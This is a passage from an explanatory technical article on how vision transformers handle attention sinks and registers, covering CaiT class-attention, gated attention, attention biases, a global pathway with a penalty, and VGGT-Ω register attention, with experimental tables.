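The Jumbo models also have more parameters. To check whether this explained their accuracy, Fuller and colleagues widened every token of the ViT-Base model with registers from 768 entries to 1,024, which gave it slightly more parameters than the Jumbo model. It reached 47.1%, almost the same as Jumbo's 47.0%, but processed only 1,800 images per second instead of 3,100. The Jumbo design therefore gets the benefit of a larger model with less loss of speed. Giving registers a separate MLP without widening them reached only 46.4%.

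Patch tokens may benefit too. The Jumbo models had fewer high-norm tokens than the models with registers and scored higher on ADE20K segmentation (44.4 vs. 42.5 for ViT-Base and 35.5 vs. 32.4 for ViT-Tiny). However, the whole model was retrained for the segmentation test, so the scores don't show how much local detail the patch tokens held beforehand.

### Adding [CLS] only in the last layers

In CaiT (2021), [CLS] joins after the patches have finished exchanging information, and it only collects information from them. In the class-attention layers, only [CLS] has a query. Each layer therefore computes one row of attention weights instead of 197, so the computation grows linearly with the number of patches rather than quadratically. The MLP in these layers also processes only [CLS].

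Touvron and colleagues varied the number of each kind of layer in DeiT-Small. In the first row, [CLS] is present from the start.

| Ordinary layers | Class-attention layers | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 79.9 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 3 | 79.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 80.3 | 4.0 |
| 11 | 1 | 80.6 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 2 | 80.8 | 4.7 |

With ten ordinary layers and two class-attention layers, the model was as accurate as one with average pooling and needed 13% fewer operations than the standard model. Replacing one more ordinary layer lowered accuracy, so the patches evidently need enough layers to exchange information.

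In the attention maps of a small CaiT, the first of the two class-attention layers concentrates on the main object, and the second covers more of the surroundings.

Late entry also removes [CLS] as a possible sink, which may be why it hurt DINOv2 until Marouani and colleagues added an attention bias.

### Letting a head do nothing

A gate lets a head reduce its output directly. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) multiply each entry of the attention output by a number between 0 and 1, which a learned map *W<sub>g</sub>* computes from the token that is reading:

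$$\tilde o_i=o_i\odot\sigma(W_g x_i)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the attention output is (2, −1) and both gates are 0.01, the head adds only (0.02, −0.01). The head can therefore add almost nothing without attending to a token with a near-zero value vector.

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 versions of gated language models and found that a separate gate for each head, placed right after attention, consistently improved performance. The gated models had no attention sink. The improvement comes partly from letting heads do nothing and partly from the nonlinear step the gate adds between the value and output maps, which would otherwise act as a single linear map. The Qwen3-Next language models use this design.

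The learned attention bias works inside the softmax. It adds a key *k′* and a value *v′* that belong to no token. If token *i* gives the extra key a weight *b<sub>i</sub>*, the weights on all real tokens shrink by a factor of 1 − *b<sub>i</sub>*, and the output becomes

$$o_i^{\text{bias}}=(1-b_i)\,o_i+b_i\,v'$$

With *b<sub>i</sub>* = 0.95 and *v′* = 0, the head keeps 5% of its ordinary output, as it would with a gate of 0.05. The bias can therefore both scale down the output and add a constant.

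In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set out to determine which of these roles sinks and massive activations play. They compared standard attention with four alternatives:

| Addition to attention | Output for token *i* | Can it scale the output down? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias | *o<sub>i</sub>* + *v′* | No |
| Bias that depends on the input | *o<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>v′* | No |
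| Attention bias | (1 − *b<sub>i</sub>*)*o<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>v′* | Yes |
| Scaling factor | *s<sub>i</sub>o<sub>i</sub>* | Yes |

An and colleagues conclude that the outliers act as scaling factors that depend on the input. Su and colleagues report that an explicit scaling factor prevented the outliers from forming and eliminated the sinks. This supports the do-nothing explanation over the idea that models mainly need a constant, since a scaling factor adds no constant. The sinks' small value vectors and their varying share of attention, from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens, also fit the do-nothing explanation.

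An attention bias moves the sink rather than removing it as a gate does. Su and colleagues describe how learned key biases absorb the attention that would have gone to the first token, so the sink is now outside the text. For images, that is enough to keep patches from acting as sinks.

*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) uses a different kind of bias. For each token, every head computes a number representing how much that token should influence all the tokens that attend to it. This makes explicit how strongly a token attracts attention in general, but it doesn't give the head a new way to do nothing.

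### A route that isn't a token

Gates don't give the model another way to share information, so Fesser and colleagues also built a global pathway, which runs alongside attention in every layer. It first computes one weight π<sub>*j*</sub> for each token and uses these weights to form a single vector *g* for the image:

$$\pi_j=\frac{\exp(w_P\cdot\tilde x_j)}{\sum_k\exp(w_P\cdot\tilde x_k)},\qquad g=\sum_j\pi_j W_V\tilde x_j$$

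Here *x̃<sub>j</sub>* is token *j* after normalisation, and *w<sub>P</sub>* and *W<sub>V</sub>* are learned. Each token then receives *g* through another learned map, *W<sub>O</sub>*, in an amount that its own gate γ<sub>*i*</sub> controls:

$$\gamma_i=\sigma(w_\gamma\cdot\tilde x_i+b_\gamma),\qquad x_i^{\text{next}}=x_i+o_i+\gamma_i W_O g$$

Every token receives a multiple of the same vector, as it would from a broadcast sink. But *g* is not a token in the sequence, so no token can attend to it. The pathway can still depend heavily on one patch *j* if π<sub>*j*</sub> is large. Such a patch would be an important source, but measures based on the attention matrix would miss it.

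A model can ignore the new pathway and keep using attention, so Fesser and colleagues add a penalty on whatever attention gives to all tokens alike. For one image, it is

$$P=\frac{\lVert\bar o\rVert^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert o_i\rVert^2},\qquad \bar o=\frac1n\sum_i o_i$$

If two tokens receive (3, 1) and (3, −1), their mean is (3, 0) and *P* is 9/10. If they receive (3, 1) and (−3, −1), *P* is zero. Shrinking all the attention updates by the same factor doesn't change *P*, so the model can't avoid the penalty that way.

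The penalty was necessary in the small copying task, where the model must find one token and add its content to all the others. With the pathway but no penalty, the source token still received 91% of the attention in the second layer, the same as without the pathway. With the penalty, no token received more than 6% in either layer, and the error stayed about the same. Replacing *g* with the vector from another sequence then changed the output in nearly the right direction (cosine similarity 0.89), so the pathway now carried the content as well.

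### Fewer sinks without better features

Fesser and colleagues then trained four ViT-L models with LeJEPA for 50 epochs. The table gives the average number of sinks per image, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, and segmentation scores as percentages. Both pathway models include the penalty.

| Design | NOP sinks | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K | VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2 | 21.2 | 60.1 |
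| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0 | 21.6 | 59.5 |
| Pathway | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9 | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| Gates and pathway | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6 | 21.7 | 61.0 |

Gates removed the NOP sinks, but broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common. The gated language models, by contrast, had no sinks at all. Fesser and colleagues attribute the increase to heads moving more of their shared computation into broadcast sinks when they have an easier way to do nothing. Adding the pathway to the gated model reduced broadcast sinks by 86%.

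The count may overstate how much the gated model broadcasts, because it uses attention weights and the lengths of value vectors, and the gate acts after both. If a head attends to a sink with an ordinary value vector and then closes its gate, it adds almost nothing, but the sink still counts as a broadcast sink. Measuring the update after the gate would show how often this happens.

The design that combines gates and the pathway has the best segmentation scores, but the gains are small and are only weak evidence that it produces better features. On ADE20K it scores 0.5 points higher than the standard model and only 0.1 higher than gates alone. Fesser and colleagues trained each design once, so their error bars reflect only repeated training of the probe. In their separate register experiments, the standard deviation between training runs of the same design was as high as 0.6 points on ADE20K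 and 1.7 on VOC. The combined design took 51 minutes per epoch to train instead of 33.

The model with the pathway alone loses much more, 3.1 points on ADE20K and 7.4 on VOC, even though it had the fewest sinks. This is possibly because the penalty applies to everything attention gives to all tokens, including constants that later layers need. Without gates, the heads also had no direct replacement for NOP sinks, and removing a sink helps only if the model can do the same job another way.

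The experiment can't show which part of the design made the model worse, because it didn't include a ViT-L with the pathway but without the penalty. The two pathway models also started with a much larger scale on what attention and the MLPs add to each token (1 instead of 0.0001), and no standard model used the larger scale. The combined model did well with the same starting scale, so the larger scale isn't harmful in every design.

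### Registers that connect images

*VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses registers for a task that requires combining information from several images. The model receives frames of the same scene and predicts the depth at every pixel and each camera's position and direction. Each frame has patch tokens, one camera token and 16 registers.

The earlier VGGT alternates between frame attention, in which tokens attend only within their own frame, and global attention, in which every token can attend to every token in all frames. VGGT-Ω replaces a quarter of the global layers with register attention. Information then passes between frames in three steps:

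1. In frame attention, the registers collect information from the patches of their own frame.
2. In register attention, the registers of all frames attend to one another, while the patches stay unchanged.
3. In the next frame attention layer, the patches can read the updated registers of their frame.

The registers therefore both collect and supply information, and exchanging it through them takes far less computation. Ten frames of 512 by 512 pixels, with 16-pixel patches, have 10,410 tokens, so a global layer computes about 108 million attention weights per head. Register attention uses only 160 tokens, so it computes 25,600 weights per head.

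Wang and colleagues measured the average distance between predicted and true 3D points in models with a billion parameters.

| Layers that connect frames | Point error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| All global attention | 0.071 |
| One quarter register attention | 0.073 |

The change cut the main network's operations by about 23% and its memory use by about 16% during training, with almost no loss in accuracy. This doesn't prove that the registers did the work of the layers they replaced, because the remaining global layers could have compensated. A model with the same layers removed but not replaced would be a useful comparison.

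A version with only register attention gives clearer evidence, because its patches can never attend to patches in another frame. Any information they receive about other frames must come through the registers. This version used 6% of the operations and processed 1,000 frames in 11.7 seconds instead of 240.2, but its accuracy dropped to about that of the original VGGT. This suggests that registers can carry a lot of information between images, though not everything the full model uses. Wang and colleagues describe this as an early observation that they haven't rigorously established.

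Unlike DINOv2, VGGT-Ω keeps its registers after the last layer. The part of the model that predicts the cameras takes them as input, so training can shape their final states directly. Wang and colleagues also froze the model and gave its registers to OpenVLA-OFT, a robot controller that follows written instructions. The controller's average success rate on a set of simulated tasks rose from 97.1% to 98.5%, roughly halving the failures. This gain shows that the registers hold useful information, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether patch tokens from the same model would help as much.

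In another test, a small network that could read only the registers learned to match videos with written descriptions. Among 100 videos, it ranked the correct description first 76.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues trained the whole model further for this test, so the registers may have acquired some of that information then.
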